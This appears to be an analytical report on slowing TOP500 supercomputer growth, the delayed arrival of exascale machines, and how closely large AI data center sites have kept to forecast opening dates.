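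### Where the curves bend

Performance growth slowed first at the bottom of the list. Burt (2015) reported in *Supercomputing Trends* that the speed of the 500th machine grew by 90 percent a year from 1994 to 2008 and by 55 percent a year after that. The change began with the June 2008 list, on which Roadrunner passed a petaflop. According to The Next Platform, the 500th machine fell only slightly short of its expected speed at first, and people took several years to notice. By November 2015 it had less than a quarter of the speed it would have had at the old growth rate.

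The combined performance of all 500 machines kept growing at its earlier rate for five more years, then slowed in June 2013. At a conference in June 2018, Erich Strohmaier, one of the list's founders, showed that the time needed for a thousandfold gain had risen from 11 years to 20, which means that annual growth had fallen from 87 percent to 41 percent (Strohmaier 2018, *Highlights of the 51st TOP500 List*). Growth has since stayed close to the newer rate. The total rose from 1.21 exaflops in June 2018 to 19.57 in November 2026, according to 翁, or 39 percent a year.

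Performance growth at the 500th spot on the list has slowed a second time. The 500th machine ran at 204 teraflops in November 2015, and The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* puts it at 1.14 petaflops in November 2019. That is growth of 54 percent a year, which matches what the editors had found. Over the next seven years it rose only to 2.86 petaflops, or 14 percent a year, so the often-quoted growth rate of 55 percent is out of date.

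The trend in the fastest machine's performance is harder to read because it rises in steps, with flat stretches of up to three years between them. The top performance only about doubled in the four years from June 2022 to June 2026, from Frontier's 1.102 exaflops to LineShine's 2.198.

| Curve | Early growth per year | Later | Most recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500th machine | 90% (1994–2008) | 54% (2015–2019) | 14% (2019–2026) |
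| Sum of all 500 | 87% (to 2013) | 41% (2013–2018) | 39% (2018–2026) |
| Fastest machine | 101% (2008–2013) | 47% (2013–2022) | 19% (2022–2026) |

New machines have also become rare. Until about 2012, roughly 190 of the 500 machines on each list were new, according to Strohmaier and colleagues. At that pace, the whole list turns over in about 16 months. The November 2026 list had 27 new machines, the fewest ever, and at that pace the list would take more than nine years to turn over.

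In November 2015, Strohmaier and colleagues expected performance to grow about a hundredfold over the next 11 years, instead of the thousandfold that past growth suggested. They also warned of a further slowdown once chips stopped improving as fast. Exactly 11 years later, all three curves are below even the hundredfold forecast.

| | November 2015 | November 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest machine | 33.9 petaflops | 2,198 petaflops | 65 times |
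| Sum of all 500 | 420 petaflops | 19,570 petaflops | 47 times |
| 500th machine | 0.204 petaflops | 2.857 petaflops | 14 times |

### The straight line to 2018 or 2019

In 2009, there was good reason to expect an exaflop within about ten years. ASCI Red passed a teraflop in June 1997, and Roadrunner passed a petaflop 11 years later, in June 2008. At the same pace, a machine would have passed an exaflop in June 2019, only about a year after the department's goal of 2018.

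Tianhe-2, a Chinese machine, took first place in June 2013 at 33.9 petaflops, 33 times Roadrunner's speed. The top speed had doubled every year on average for five years, and at that rate it would pass an exaflop in the spring of 2018. The trend therefore made the official date of 2018 look more likely in 2013 than it had in 2009, although the department had just abandoned that date.

Frontier reached an exaflop in June 2022, 14 years after Roadrunner, and was 1,074 times as fast. Performance grew 33-fold in the five years from Roadrunner to Tianhe-2, but the next 33-fold increase, from Tianhe-2 to Frontier, took nine years.

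Slower growth accounts for about three of the four extra years, and extrapolating from an exceptional run accounts for about one. Growth between 2008 and 2013 was unusually fast, and Tianhe-2 was an unusual machine. *An Analysis of System Balance and Architectural Trends Based on Top500 Supercomputers* (Sim, Khan and Vazhkudai, 2020) covers 26 years of lists and shows that the gap between the top machine and the median was widest in June 2013, at almost 400 times. A trend line drawn through that point was too steep. The longer trend pointed to 2019, three years before Frontier reached exascale.

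The combined speed of all 500 machines also fell behind the old rate of growth. It was 1.17 teraflops in June 1993 and passed a million times that at about the time of the June 2018 list, 25 years later. At the old rate, a millionfold gain takes 22 years. A different purchasing decision could have moved Frontier's date by a year or two, but no single buyer controls the total, so its three-year delay makes it unlikely that Frontier's date was just bad luck.

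A forecaster in 2009 probably could not have done better, because the 500th machine had barely begun to fall behind. The editors' 2015 forecast of a hundredfold gain in 11 years, or 52 percent a year, would have helped a great deal. Starting from Tianhe-2's arrival in June 2013, that rate gives an exaflop in July 2021. Starting from November 2015, when Tianhe-2 was still first, it gives December 2023. Frontier arrived between those dates. Even the right growth rate left more than two years of uncertainty, because performance at the top of the list rises in jumps and the forecast date depends on the starting point.

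Counted from June 2009, the naive 11-year trend line did no worse than the department's goal, with an overrun ratio of 1.3 compared with 1.4.

### Machines stopped getting bigger

A supercomputer gets faster if its processors get faster or if it has more of them. Strohmaier and colleagues separated these two effects by looking at new machines without accelerators and counting their sockets, each of which holds one processor chip. Speed per socket grew by 45 percent a year both before and after 2008. The number of sockets grew by 29 percent a year before 2008 and by 7 percent a year afterwards. Together, these rates give annual performance growth of 87 percent before 2008 and 55 percent afterwards, so slower growth in the number of sockets accounts for practically the whole slowdown.

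This seems to contradict Strohmaier's 2019 explanation that the end of Dennard scaling caused the break. If speed per socket never slowed, it is unclear how a problem with chips could have been the cause.

HPL scores may overstate how much newer chips helped many buyers. Chipmakers added cores once clock speeds stalled, and HPL scores kept climbing because the benchmark divides easily among them. Many other programs do not divide so easily, and The Next Platform pointed out that doubling the number of cores speeds them up less than doubling the clock rate would. Even as HPL scores rose steadily, a company running such programs got less for its money from each new generation of chips, so it had less reason to buy a bigger machine. This explanation is plausible, but the TOP500 has no data on how fast buyers' own programs ran.

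Strohmaier also offered an explanation for why growth at the top of the list did not slow until 2013. The slowest machines mostly belong to companies, which buy less when new machines are poor value, while the fastest belong to government laboratories with steady budgets. Strohmaier suggested that when new chips disappointed the laboratories, they saved for another year or two and bought a larger machine, until they could not delay any longer. If so, the gap between the top and the rest of the list should have widened between 2008 and 2013. Sim and colleagues found a record gap in June 2013, which fits this explanation but does not strongly confirm it, since one huge Chinese machine could have produced the gap by itself.

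The fastest machines allow a more direct test, because speed is power multiplied by speed per watt and both figures are available for them. Sim and colleagues give Roadrunner 0.44 gigaflops per watt, which implies 2.3 megawatts. Feldman's *TOP500 Meanderings* (2017) gives 17.8 megawatts for Tianhe-2, though it misprints the unit as kilowatts. Frontier started at about 21 megawatts. LineShine draws 42.2 megawatts, according to *Ефект плато в ексафлопсну еру* (Компьютерное Обозрение, 2026).

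| Period | Machines compared | Speed | Power | Speed per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2008 to June 2013 | Roadrunner and Tianhe-2 | 33 times | 7.6 times | 4.3 times |
| June 2013 to June 2022 | Tianhe-2 and Frontier | 33 times | 1.2 times | 27 times |
| June 2022 to June 2026 | Frontier and LineShine | 2.0 times | 2.0 times | 1.0 times |

The yearly doubling before 2013 came more from rising power use, which grew by 50 percent a year, than from better chips, which raised efficiency by 34 percent a year. Between 2013 and 2022, efficiency improved faster, at 44 percent a year, but growth at the top of the list slowed because the leading machine's power use hardly increased.

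Power could not have kept rising at the old rate for long. Five more years of 50 percent annual growth would have brought the top system to about 135 megawatts in 2018, when American laboratories could supply 20 to 30. According to Feldman, an owner at that limit can build a bigger facility, wait for more efficient hardware, or rent computing from a cloud provider. All three slow the list's performance growth. In June 2018, the new leader, Summit, ran at 122 petaflops on 8.8 megawatts. An exaflop that year, the original target date, would have taken about eight Summits and 72 megawatts.

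Since 2022 the pattern has reversed. Power has doubled and efficiency has not improved. Part of this is specific to LineShine, whose builders could not buy American GPUs because of export controls. El Capitan, in second place, achieves 61 gigaflops per watt, 17 percent more than Frontier did in 2022, but that is a very small gain for the two and a half years between their first exascale results. Slower chip improvement, at least for 64-bit arithmetic, is a good explanation here, though it was not for the earlier breaks.

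### Older machines, tighter budgets and waiting buyers

Owners also keep their machines longer. The Next Platform reported that the average age of a listed machine doubled between 2008 and 2013, from 7.6 months to more than 15. A one-time increase of about eight months puts the list about eight months behind where it would have been. At the old rate, performance grew by a factor of 1.5 in eight months. By 2015 the 500th machine was a factor of 4.5 below the old trend, so ageing can account for only a small part of the shortfall.

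The ageing of machines on the TOP500 list slows performance growth year after year only if the machines keep getting older. That may be happening now, as fewer new machines are joining the list. The Next Platform counted 45 in November 2025, already few by historical standards, and a year later there were 27. But long service may be a result of slow progress as much as a cause, because owners who expect little from a new machine have less reason to replace the old one. The list alone can't establish which came first.

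The recession that began in 2007 was an early explanation for the first slowdown because the two coincided. A recession would explain a temporary dip in spending, but the performance of the 500th-ranked machine never returned to its earlier trend, so the recession can at most have triggered the change.

Slower growth in budgets would be a longer-lasting cause of the same kind, but the change looks too small. Feldman reported that Hyperion Research forecast in 2012 that spending on high-performance servers would grow by 7.3 percent a year, and in 2017 that it would grow by 5.8 percent. Actual spending may have differed from these forecasts, but a drop of 1.5 percentage points does not come close to explaining why growth in the TOP500's total performance fell from 87 percent to about 40 percent.

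Morgan (2026), in *AMD And Nvidia Are Neck And Neck In HPC Supercomputing*, nevertheless attributes the slowdown much more to budgets than to technology. This makes sense as a claim about remedies, since more money could have closed the gap with existing chips. In November 2025 The Next Platform estimated that on the historical trend the largest machine would have a theoretical peak of about 8 exaflops, almost three times the 2.8 exaflops of El Capitan, the leader at the time. But a machine the size of almost three El Capitans would draw about 84 megawatts, more than twice what the Department of Energy's laboratories could supply to one machine under their 2018 request. Its buyer would have to pay for a new building and power connection as well as the computer. The curve could therefore flatten even if budgets grew, as long as they grew too slowly to cover the rising cost of staying on the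 trend.

The Next Platform suggested another reason in November 2019, when that autumn's list had one of the lowest turnovers on record and no new machine in the top 24. Universities, companies and smaller countries might be waiting to see how the new exascale designs performed before buying anything similar. If waiting had been the main cause, purchases should have recovered once Frontier and similar machines were shown to work well. Growth in the list's total performance did rise, from 25 percent a year between June 2018 and November 2019 to 42 percent a year over the next seven years. But much of that increase came from the five exascale machines, which now provide 38 percent of the total. Further down the list, where the hesitant buyers' machines would appear, growth fell to 14 percent a year and the number of new machines fell to a record low. Waiting may therefore explain a quiet year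 or two around 2019, but not the seven years since.

Chip speed did not directly cause the slowdowns of 2008 and 2013, and a temporary recession cannot have caused a permanent change. A limit on power accounts for the slower growth at the top of the list from 2013 to 2022. It is still uncertain why ordinary buyers stopped enlarging their machines in 2008. Price, power and the difficulty of using more cores would all have led to fewer sockets, so the data hardly distinguish between them, and the TOP500 does not record what anyone paid.

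### Machines that nobody submits

China's national laboratories mostly keep their machines off the TOP500 list, as do the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois and most AI companies. If the performance of these missing machines has grown faster than that of the listed ones, the real slowdown is smaller than the list suggests.

China's participation matters most at the top of the list. LineShine took first place in June 2026, ending years of Chinese absence, according to James (2026) in *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth*. Morgan gives theoretical peaks of about 1.5 exaflops for OceanLight and 2.05 exaflops for Tianhe-3, the two exascale machines that China never submitted.

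Including OceanLight and Tianhe-3 would change these figures only slightly. If either machine sustained an exaflop in 2021, the step from petaflop to exaflop took 13 years instead of 14, still two years longer than the step from teraflop to petaflop. Growth at the top since then would look even slower, because LineShine would be compared with a faster machine than Frontier. The two machines' combined peak of 3.55 exaflops would add at most 18 percent to the list's total performance. Spread over the years since June 2018, that would raise annual growth from 39 percent to about 42 percent.

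At the bottom of the list, China once had the opposite effect. The number of Chinese machines rose from 37 to 109 between two lists in 2015 and reached 227 in November 2019. The Next Platform complained that many were not really supercomputers. Chinese internet companies had divided their clusters into partitions and run the benchmark on each one, so one data center could take many places on the list. Morgan still leaves out cloud and telecom machines when analysing new entries, because they do little scientific work.

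These entries may have exaggerated the second slowdown of the 500th machine. While companies kept adding fast new partitions, they pushed slower machines off the list and raised the speed needed to stay on it. Once they lost interest, this threshold would have risen more slowly even if everyone else bought computers as before. The timing fits, since the threshold slowed after 2019, when Chinese entries were close to half the list. But there is no available count of who stopped submitting to confirm this, and the jump in entries in 2015 is evidence against a large effect, because the threshold rose by 25 percent in that half-year, the same as it would at 55 percent a year.

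AI companies leave a far larger gap in the TOP500 list. An HPL run requires weeks of preparation and takes a whole cluster away from paying work for hours, and AI customers do not need the result. *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the benchmark as a distraction for the owners of private clusters. Microsoft's Eagle, in seventh place at 561 petaflops, is one of the few large cloud machines on the list.

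Lux, the AI cluster at Oak Ridge, scores about 55 teraflops per GPU on HPL. At that rate, around 360,000 GPUs would match all 500 listed machines combined. According to 翁, the research group Epoch AI estimates that the world's installed AI computing power equals more than 15 million Nvidia H100 chips. The two chips are not equivalent, and newer AI chips often have weaker 64-bit arithmetic, but under any reasonable adjustment the listed machines are only a small part of the total.

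翁 reported that the organisers accept that growth has moved to "AI factories", and from machines built for the largest single problems to machines that serve many users at once. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, likewise links the record low in new entries to AI data centers taking up new hardware. Some buyers may own new machines and not report them, which would make the recent slowdown partly an artefact of reporting. Others, such as universities, may be unable to afford chips because AI companies are buying so many, which would make the slowdown a real decline in scientific computing. Both would reduce the number of new entries, so we cannot tell from the list which is happening.

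Neither the omission of AI clusters nor changes in Chinese participation explains the slowdowns after 2008 and 2013. There were no large AI clusters to omit in those years, and Chinese participation was still rising in 2015, which would, if anything, have made the slowdown look milder. Exascale's three-year delay relative to its historical trend is therefore real, even if the figures since 2019 are unreliable.

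The TOP500 is still a nearly complete record of large government machines outside China, and it dates their results better than press releases do. It can also give a lower bound on growth, since every listed machine has actually run. But it no longer measures how fast the world's computing capacity is growing. Applying its growth rate of 39 percent a year to AI clusters would mean using a rate from a shrinking part of the market, where most owners cannot simply buy more power.

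## How AI data centers are keeping to their announced dates

AI clusters have no public test that marks the day they start working, like HPL for supercomputers, so evidence about delays comes from satellite images, permits and company statements. Most large sites with dated forecasts have opened a few months late, but the size of the largest site has kept growing at close to its earlier rate.

### What the growth trends project

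*Trends in AI Supercomputers* gathered data on about 500 AI systems from 2019 to early 2025, using web searches, company announcements and TOP500 entries. It fitted an exponential curve to the theoretical 16-bit speeds of the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started running. Speed grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, doubling every nine months, while the TOP500's total speed grows by 39 percent a year. Each year, the number of chips and the speed of each chip both rose by a factor of 1.6, power doubled, and hardware cost grew by a factor of 1.9.

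The leading AI supercomputer in March 2025 was Colossus in Memphis, with 200,000 chips, about $7 billion of hardware and a power demand of 300 megawatts. One study projected that, if trends continued, the leading system in June 2030 would have two million chips, $200 billion of hardware and a power demand of 9 gigawatts. According to the study, companies could obtain the chips and the money, but they probably could not get 9 gigawatts at one site and would likely spread training across several.

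So far that projection has been too low. It put the leader at 600 megawatts in June 2026 and 1 gigawatt a year later. By mid-June 2026 Colossus 2, a newer Memphis site owned by SpaceXAI, had 946 megawatts of IT power (the electricity available to the computing equipment), or about 1.2 gigawatts including cooling. The comparison slightly overstates the site's progress, because a data center does not necessarily run as a single cluster.

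In September 2026 Epoch AI measured growth in IT power using 308 dated milestones from 86 sites, most of them estimated from permits and from cooling equipment visible in satellite images. It kept only the milestones that exceeded all earlier ones. That left six, ranging from 237 megawatts at a Google site in August 2024 to 946 megawatts at Colossus 2. A curve fitted to the six rises by a factor of 2.3 a year, doubling every ten months.

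The growth estimate rests on only six data points, and in two of them Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana exceeded its own earlier capacity. When the researchers added random errors to the dates and power figures 10,000 times, most of the resulting growth rates fell between 1.5 and 2.9 times a year. Doubling every ten months until June 2030 would give a site with 26 gigawatts of IT power. The sites now planned for 2027 and 2028 imply growth of only 1.5 times a year, which would give about 5 gigawatts by then, or 7 with cooling. The 9-gigawatt projection is much closer to the slower path.

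Computing power has grown faster than electrical power because chips keep improving. In a June 2026 analysis, Epoch AI measured each site's capacity as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match its peak 8-bit speed. By that measure, the record capacity doubled every seven months.

### Forecast dates and outcomes

Epoch AI has published dated forecasts for individual sites since *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). It bases them on construction progress and permit applications, so they are not the companies' own promises, though they draw on the same schedules. Several are for the date when a site's total power passes 1 gigawatt. Total power is typically about 1.3 times IT power, so 1 gigawatt corresponds to roughly 770 megawatts of IT power.

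The table compares these forecasts with Epoch's later records, up to 30 November 2026. Where a forecast gave only a month, the slip is measured from the middle of that month.

| Site (owner) | Milestone | Forecast made | Forecast date | Latest status | Slip in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft) | First phase | November 2025 | March 2026 | Running in April 2026 | 1 |
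| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft) | Whole site | November 2025 | September 2027 | Expected May 2028 | 8 so far |
| Hyperion (Meta) | First phase | November 2025 | January 2028 | Expected January 2028 | 0 so far |
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | 1 GW in total | November 2025 | January 2026 | Reached in March 2026 | 2 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1 GW in total | November 2025 | February 2026 | Reached in June 2026 | 4 |
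| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 1 GW in total | November 2025 | March 2026 | About 0.8 GW | At least 8 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 1 GW in total | November 2025 | May 2026 | About 0.9 GW | At least 6 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle) | 1 GW in total | November 2025 | July 2026 | Reached by early November 2026 | 2 to 4 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | 820,000 H100 equivalents | June 2026 | 21 June 2026 | Reached in autumn 2026 | About 4 |
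| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1.1 million H100 equivalents | June 2026 | 1 July 2026 | Reached in mid-June 2026 | None |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 1 million H100 equivalents | June 2026 | 1 October 2026 | 770,000 | At least 2 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle) | 1 million H100 equivalents | June 2026 | 1 November 2026 | Reached by early November 2026 | None |

All five of Epoch's November 2025 forecasts for when data centers would reach 1 gigawatt were too early. If errors were equally likely in both directions and unrelated, that would happen one time in 32. The errors are probably related, though, because Epoch used the same method for every site. Epoch wrote in June that delays to future sites were more likely than accelerations.

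Fairwater Atlanta is a doubtful case. Epoch originally listed it under the name of its town, Fayetteville, and called it "borderline 1 GW". Epoch's June 2026 data list no expansion after that month, so the site may be smaller than Epoch first thought.

The overrun ratios were 1.9 for New Carlisle and 2.2 for Colossus 2, but both forecasts covered only two or three months, so even a short delay produced a high ratio. Colossus 2's ratio was much lower when measured from the start of construction. SpaceXAI had projected 12 months to reach 1 gigawatt, and the site took about 16. The other sites Epoch was following in 2025 needed up to 3.6 years.

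Fairwater Wisconsin's completion date has moved the most. In November 2025 it was 22 months away, and in September 2026 it was still 20 months away. Its planned size does not seem to have grown. Epoch first expected the site to cost a little over $100 billion, which would buy about 2.3 gigawatts of IT power at Epoch's typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt, the same capacity as in the current plan.

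Most of the slips are no larger than the uncertainty in the dates. In the June analysis, Epoch expects its operational dates for record-setting sites to be within three months of the actual dates 80 percent of the time. The September analysis gives a margin of six months. The power figures are also uncertain, by a factor of 1.4 in either direction according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Prometheus now stands at 676 megawatts of IT power, which matches none of the steps in the September forecast, so Epoch must have revised its estimate of the site. Part of the apparent delay may come from that revision.

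The method can also miss delays. Epoch AI assumes by default that a building starts operating 150 days after workers finish its roof, and moves the date later only if cooling or power equipment is still missing by then. Satellite images would not show chips that arrive late or fail in testing. At Aurora, eleven months passed between installing the last blade and reaching an exaflop, and the building was already finished. Companies also define "operational" differently. Some count from the day a site can draw power, and others from the day the chips are running.

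### How individual sites fell behind

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip and data center industries, has published the most detailed histories of delays. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) reconstructed several delays from filings, earnings calls and satellite images.

DataOne, a developer, is building a data center campus in New Jersey for Nebius, a cloud company. In March 2025 it promised 25 megawatts by July, 50 by September and 100 by the end of the year. Some suppliers delivered late, and the cooling and electrical equipment took much longer to install than the walls and roof took to build. DataOne delivered the first 25 megawatts around October and the next 25 in January or February 2026. SemiAnalysis points out that reaching 50 megawatts in ten or eleven months is still very fast for the industry.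 The promise was unusually ambitious, and DataOne had never built a data center in the United States.

Core Scientific, a former Bitcoin miner, told investors that it would deliver 250 megawatts to the cloud company CoreWeave by the end of 2025, at several sites including one in Denton, Texas. It then ran into permit problems, bad weather and a redesign to accommodate Nvidia's newer GB200 systems. In late October several Denton buildings had no chillers. According to Epoch's data, the Denton site had 67 megawatts at the end of December and 262 the following July.

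Stargate, OpenAI's data center program, includes one of the more punctual large sites and one of the most delayed. Abilene, in Texas, passed 1 gigawatt within about four months of the date Epoch first forecast, and in November it met the June forecast to within days. The Stargate campus in New Mexico, which Oracle is developing, was publicly due to start operating in the last quarter of 2026, but in June 2026 Oracle told investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027. SemiAnalysis expects no power there until 2029.

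The New Mexico campus was going to generate its own electricity from gas. Oracle's partners applied for permits for two separate plants, each with a limit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the level at which stricter rules apply. State regulators calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons, postponed their decision and ordered a public hearing. In April 2026 Oracle withdrew the applications for turbines and proposed cleaner fuel cells instead, but these also need gas, and the pipeline had not been approved. New Mexico refused to let it cross state land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review that made the contractual start date of 15 August impossible.

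In November, Epoch still listed the New Mexico campus for completion in 2028, a year or more before SemiAnalysis expects it to receive its first electricity. Both groups had access to the same public filings. SemiAnalysis's later date is more believable because its account of the pipeline is specific, although Oracle could still find another source of power.

Aurora and Frontier waited for processors or small electronic parts. At these AI sites, the known causes of delay are mostly construction, electrical equipment and permits. The difference may partly reflect what outsiders can observe, since chip shipments aren't public the way permit hearings are.

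### What the delay trackers count

Several firms count delays across the industry. Sightline Climate, which sells data on energy projects, tracks 777 data centers of more than 50 megawatts announced since 2024, with 190 gigawatts of planned capacity in total. It compares each project's promised date with permits, grid connections and signs of construction. Sightline Climate (2026) reported in March that 26 percent of the capacity expected in 2025 had been delayed, and predicted that 30 to 50 percent of the capacity due in 2026 would be delayed beyond the end of the year.

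Latitude Media (2026) and Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) both give the 26 percent figure as a share of 110 projects, not of capacity. If late projects are smaller than average, the share of capacity that is late would be below 26 percent.

Sightline's forecast that 30 to 50 percent of the capacity due in 2026 would be late also does not fit well with its evidence. Of the 16 gigawatts due that year, it found only 5 under construction. The other 11 had made no visible progress, and construction typically takes 12 to 18 months, so almost 70 percent of the capacity should have been late. For the forecast to hold, developers would have to start and finish 3 to 6 of those 11 gigawatts in under ten months. Either Sightline expected unusually fast construction or it had reason to think that its count of projects under construction was incomplete.

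Even at the pessimistic end of the forecast, with half of the 16 gigawatts arriving on time, the world would add 8 gigawatts in 2026, compared with a record of nearly 6 in 2025. Axios reported that Sightline had found only nine cancelled projects.

SynMax, a satellite analytics company, says in *Paper GWs vs. Real Progress* (2026) that it checks construction on more than 2,600 projects at 680 locations every week, using satellites and drones with heat-sensing cameras. The drones can help show whether equipment in a finished building is running. SynMax's *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* describes how the company rates each project's progress from 0 to 7 and uses the rating to predict when the project will open.

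The Financial Times reported, using SynMax's data, that about 40 percent of the American AI data center projects due in 2026 were likely to be more than three months late, including projects for Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies denied being behind schedule, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*.

SynMax's own estimate of missing capacity was much smaller. In January it expected 2026 capacity to fall at least 4 gigawatts, or 18 percent, short of the planned 22.6. The two figures are compatible because a project due in March that opens in August is more than three months late but still counts towards the year's total.

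SynMax also found that, as of January 2026, builders had not started clearing land for 79 percent of the projects due in 2027. This is weaker evidence of delay than it sounds, because the deadline was up to two years away and a project that takes 12 to 18 months could start later and still finish on time. A similar figure in January 2027 would be much stronger evidence.

The trackers disagree most about how much capacity the industry had promised. For 2026, SynMax counted 22.6 gigawatts in the United States alone, while Sightline counted 16 worldwide. Even after subtracting the shortfall it expected, SynMax predicted more new capacity than Sightline's total for all planned projects. A percentage from one tracker therefore can't be applied to a total from the other.

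Later counts of delayed projects often omit the total number of projects. The Yeshiva World's *AI BUILDOUT STUMBLES* (2026) relayed a count of at least 47 major American projects delayed or cancelled during 2026. That would be a third of the 140 projects Sightline expected to open that year, but less than 2 percent of those SynMax tracks.

McLaren (2026) reported in *Data center cancellations double* that $64 billion of planned investment had stopped in the third quarter of 2026. At Epoch's typical costs, that would pay for about 1.5 gigawatts of IT power if the budgets included chips, or 4.6 gigawatts if they covered only buildings and electrical equipment. Both are small next to the 190 gigawatts in Sightline's database, though the doubling of cancellations suggests they are becoming a more serious problem than they were in March.

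Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) is the most sceptical about announcements. Uptime, which certifies data centers, expects half of the proposals above 100 megawatts to be built and half of those to reach their planned power, so it concludes that owners will use 25 percent of the planned total. This is too low on Uptime's own assumptions, because sites that fall short of their planned power still use some. If the sites that fall short reached half of their planned power on average, the total would be about 37 percent.

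### SemiAnalysis's rebuttal

In a June 2026 article, Knuhtsen and colleagues disputed the claim that half of that year's American data center capacity would be late or cancelled. They traced it to a Bloomberg report, based on Sightline's data, that other outlets had exaggerated. They object that such counts take announcements at face value. Anyone can announce a gigawatt campus, and many who do have no customer, financing or grid connection. In April 2026 the Texas grid operator had requests to connect more than 410 gigawatts of large users, most of them data centers, although demand in the state has never exceeded about 85 gigawatts.

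Data City, a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Texas, was due to have its first 300 megawatts in 2026, but satellite images show no construction. The developer Cloudburst planned only 50 megawatts for 2026 at a site that may eventually reach 1,200, but some public estimates wrongly included all 1,200 that year. SemiAnalysis places projects like these in 2028 or later until they have at least two of land, a power source and permits. On that basis, its forecast for capacity that the largest cloud companies build for themselves changed by only about 1 percent in six months, and its forecast for rented data centers by less than 5 percent.

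SemiAnalysis also argued that Sightline had missed most of the construction under way, since the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 gigawatts. Epoch's data support this. Six sites (Colossus 2, New Carlisle, Abilene, Prometheus and Microsoft's two Fairwater campuses) added about 3.3 gigawatts of IT power, or 4.3 gigawatts of total power, in the first eleven months of 2026. That would leave less than 1 gigawatt of Sightline's 5 for all other projects worldwide, but Epoch lists more than that at Meta's smaller American sites alone.

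The stability of SemiAnalysis's forecast is less persuasive evidence of how often developers keep their promises, because the forecast already assumes that most announcements are unrealistic and will barely move when those projects fail. A year-end total also doesn't reflect delays within the year. New Carlisle's slip from January to March and Colossus 2's from February to June had no effect on capacity in December. SemiAnalysis's total can therefore be correct even if many projects are months late, as SynMax reports.

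The reliability of an announced date therefore depends heavily on who announced it. SemiAnalysis's examples suggest that a date from a new developer with no customer is nearly worthless, while Epoch's record suggests that a large company with a building already under construction will be a few months late. An average delay across both groups would be a poor estimate for either.

All three firms sell data and stand to gain from their conclusions. SynMax offers investors drone flights over sites of their choice, which are worth more if hidden delays are common. Sightline's clients include large power companies such as NextEra and Southern Company, which need to know how many of the planned data centers will actually need electricity. SemiAnalysis sells a competing forecast, and its article repeatedly directs readers to it. The firms may still be right, but outsiders cannot check their full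 lists of projects. Epoch also sells custom research, but it publishes its data, which covered about 44 percent of the world's AI computing power in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

### Why the record can keep growing when many projects are late

Only one site has to open on time for the record for the largest site to be broken on schedule. Suppose that five companies are each building a site large enough to set a new record, and that each site has a 40 percent chance of being more than three months late. If their problems are unrelated, there is only about a 1 percent chance that all five will be late. Otherwise, at least one opens roughly on schedule and takes the record. A shared problem, such as a shortage of one kind of chip, would make it much more likely that all five are late.

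Uniform delays don't change the growth rate. If every site opened four months late, the growth curve would shift four months later and keep the same slope. The ten-month doubling time comes from sites that had already opened, several of them late, so it already includes typical delays. Growth would slow only if delays grew longer from one generation of sites to the next, or if companies stopped planning sites large enough to sustain it.

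In November 2026 the record nearly caught up with the trend. At the start of the month New Carlisle led with 1,037 megawatts of IT power. On the September curve the record would have been about 1,330 megawatts, so it was nearly four months behind. By the end of the month Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 1,246 megawatts, less than two months behind. Colossus 2 had also reached 1.475 million H100 equivalents of computing power, almost exactly on the June curve. That matched the 1.4 million Epoch had predicted for it in November 2025, even though it passed 1 gigawatt four months late.

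Delays matter much more when only a few sites could set the next record, as in 2028. Epoch expects three sites to raise the record that year, ending with Fairwater Wisconsin at 2,263 megawatts in May, but each would have only about half the power that the trend predicts. Fairwater's delay accounts for much of this shortfall. If Microsoft had finished the site in September 2027, as Epoch first forecast, it would have opened with 84 percent of the power the trend predicts. Opening eight months later, it would have only 49 percent, because the trend nearly doubles in that time.

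Epoch's list for 2028 could still change, because it includes a planned site only once construction has begun. SpaceXAI took about 16 months to bring Colossus 2 to 1 gigawatt, so a company that starts building at that speed in early 2027 could have a very large site running by mid-2028. Epoch describes its 2028 figures as at most weak evidence of a slowdown.

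## How far the exascale record applies to AI cluster projections

AI sites have kept closer to schedule than exascale machines did, but most of the forecasts they met or narrowly missed covered less than a year. Projections for 2030 cover a much longer period and involve sites several times larger than any now running. The exascale record is useful because it shows how long-range forecasts for unprecedented computers turned out, which is not yet known for AI clusters.

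Few forecasters seem to have used that record. The nearest example comes from Horst Simon, who won the bet that no supercomputer would reach an exaflop by 2019. In *Exponential Technologies*, a talk given in Paris, Simon (2025) showed the projection of a 9-gigawatt AI supercomputer in 2030 alongside the TOP500's growth curves. He had told Bashor in 2014 that "straight line" extrapolation to exascale was wrong. He did not apply that correction to AI in the talk, though he named power, chip architecture and algorithms as major challenges to its growth.

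*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the source of that projection, gives some reason to doubt the comparison. Leading AI systems grew 2.5-fold a year, while the TOP500's fastest machine historically grew 1.45-fold a year. The paper attributes the gap to specialised chips and to companies raising their spending much faster than governments did.

### The argument in four premises

Nobody appears to have set out the argument from exascale in full. It needs at least these premises:

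1. Official dates for exascale machines were usually too early.
2. The main causes would affect any very large new computer, whoever bought it.
3. Projections for AI clusters are the same kind of forecast as the exascale dates.
4. AI companies have no better ways than the Department of Energy (DOE) of avoiding or absorbing delays.

If all four hold, AI clusters should overrun by roughly the same proportion.

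Premise 1 is mostly true. Six of DOE's nine dated forecasts had overrun ratios above 1.0, and only the 2014 plan proved too pessimistic. But the nine forecasts cover only three machines, so they are much weaker evidence than forecasts for nine separate projects would be.

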